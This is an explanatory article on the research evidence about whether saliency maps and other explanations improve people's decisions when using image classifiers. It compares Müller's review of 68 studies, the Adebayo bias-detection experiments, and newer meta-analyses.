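Adebayo and colleagues considered saliency maps of limited value, but Müller lists both of their experiments, from 2020 and 2022, as showing a benefit in at least one condition. Müller mentions their conclusion, so the disagreement is about what should count as a benefit.

In the 2022 experiment, SmoothGrad maps lowered the biased network's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had not been warned, and left the normal network's median at 4. Müller interprets this as the maps helping, because they lowered people's opinion of only the biased network. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people rejected that network, and a middling rating of 3 does not amount to rejection.

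Which reading is more useful depends on the decision. A company choosing between the two networks would prefer the normal one if its testers had maps, and would have no reason to prefer either if they did not. A company that had only the biased network, and held back any network with a median rating below 3, would release it with or without maps. Someone inspecting a new model usually has no second network to compare it with, so Adebayo and colleagues' stricter standard is the better test of whether maps would prevent an unknown bias from reaching users.

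The 2020 experiment is harder to count as showing a benefit under either interpretation, because it had no group without maps. If neither experiment counted as showing a benefit, the share of studies that did would fall from 55 to 51 per cent overall, and from eight of nine to six of nine for bias detection.

### Comparisons with other explanations

In 25 studies, researchers compared plain saliency maps with extended versions or with other kinds of explanation. Plain maps did worse in 19, better in four, and neither clearly better nor worse in two. Explanations did especially well when they showed both where the model looked and what it detected there, for example by adding similar pictures or scores for particular concepts to the map.

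The comparisons in which another display beat a plain saliency map are weaker evidence against plain maps than they seem. About half of the publications used their user study to evaluate a new technique, and Müller warns that such studies are often designed to show the new method at its best. The better-performing display also usually contained more information than the map alone, so a fair comparison would need to account for the extra time and effort it takes to use.

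Adding saliency maps to confidence scores had mixed results across the six publications that Müller lists. In one of the other studies, by Jungmann and colleagues, maps alone did not help radiologists diagnose breast cancer more accurately. Their accuracy improved when they also saw the AI's predictions and scores, so the improvement may have come from those rather than the maps.

### Ratings and automatic measures

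Experiments like these are expensive, so developers often use ratings or computed measures of map quality instead. Neither reliably predicts how well people will perform.

Users' satisfaction and trust can stay the same when their performance differs, as in Kares and colleagues' comparison of three kinds of map. They also describe a study by Khadivpour and colleagues, with only 20 participants, in which people preferred Grad-CAM to LIME but were about equally accurate with both. Before collecting their own data, Kares and colleagues predicted that guided backpropagation would do best on both users' reactions and users' performance, but it did best on neither.

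*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), by Reinhard and three colleagues, covers 107 papers on experiments with many kinds of explanations. According to the paper, researchers have only fragmented knowledge of how explanations, people's perceptions and actual outcomes are related. A developer therefore has little basis for assuming that an explanation people like will also improve their decisions.

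Many automatic measures test whether a map is faithful to the model, but a faithful map can still be hard for a person to use. Müller reports that Biessmann and Refiano (2019) found this mismatch when people classified faces from the parts that different methods selected. They also warned that the explanations people find easiest to use may lead them to repeat the AI's errors. In Lu and colleagues' study, people classified images more accurately from connected regions than from scattered pixels, but the automatic measures did not match these results.

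Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, found more agreement. They hid everything in a picture except the regions that Grad-CAM or another method, XRAI, had marked as most important, then had people and a ResNet classify what remained. The method whose regions were easier for people to classify was usually also the easier one for the network. Grad-CAM worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for single objects, and the reverse was true of XRAI. People's ratings of the regions also matched their performance.

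The agreement did not hold when other people had chosen the regions, by drawing them or through their eye movements. This is a problem for measures that score a map by its similarity to human attention, because regions useful to a person may not be useful to the network, or the reverse. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that people may not choose the best regions for each other either. When people ranked parts of a scene by importance, they put the main object first and left out its surroundings. Other people then needed fewer regions to recognise the scene when the network had chosen them than when people had.

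The ratings in Müller and colleagues' experiments may have been accurate because people could see whether a region was enough to recognise a scene. Someone rating a saliency map for an unfamiliar X-ray can't tell by looking whether the map would expose an error. The experiments' task also differs from failure prediction, because people did not have to judge a model's answer.

### Newer reviews

The journal version of Müller's review, published in 2025 after peer review, covers the same 68 studies. Its abstract still reports that it is quite common for saliency maps to make no difference or to hurt users' performance, and that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcomes. It no longer mentions that maps help with wrong predictions in one kind of task and with correct predictions in the other.

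*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles, so it estimates the average size of an effect instead of counting outcomes. The articles cover many kinds of classification task, not only images. Across 4,589 participants, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. Adding explanations to AI advice produced only a small gain over the advice alone, based on 7,706 participants. This result is slightly more favourable to explanations than that of the 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered only nine articles.

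Haag also found that studies at higher risk of bias, those whose methods were more likely to distort the results, reported larger gains. If the same is true of saliency map studies, Müller's counts overstate how helpful the maps are, because the review did not exclude weak studies.

The two reviews differ on whether the kind of explanation matters. Haag found no significant difference in performance between explanations that show which features influenced an answer (including saliency maps), similar examples, and counterfactuals. In Müller's review, plain maps usually did worse than the alternatives. These findings could both be correct, because the reviews cover different tasks and many of Müller's alternatives were combinations that included a map. But Haag's result is a reason not to assume that replacing a saliency map with another kind of explanation will improve people's decisions.
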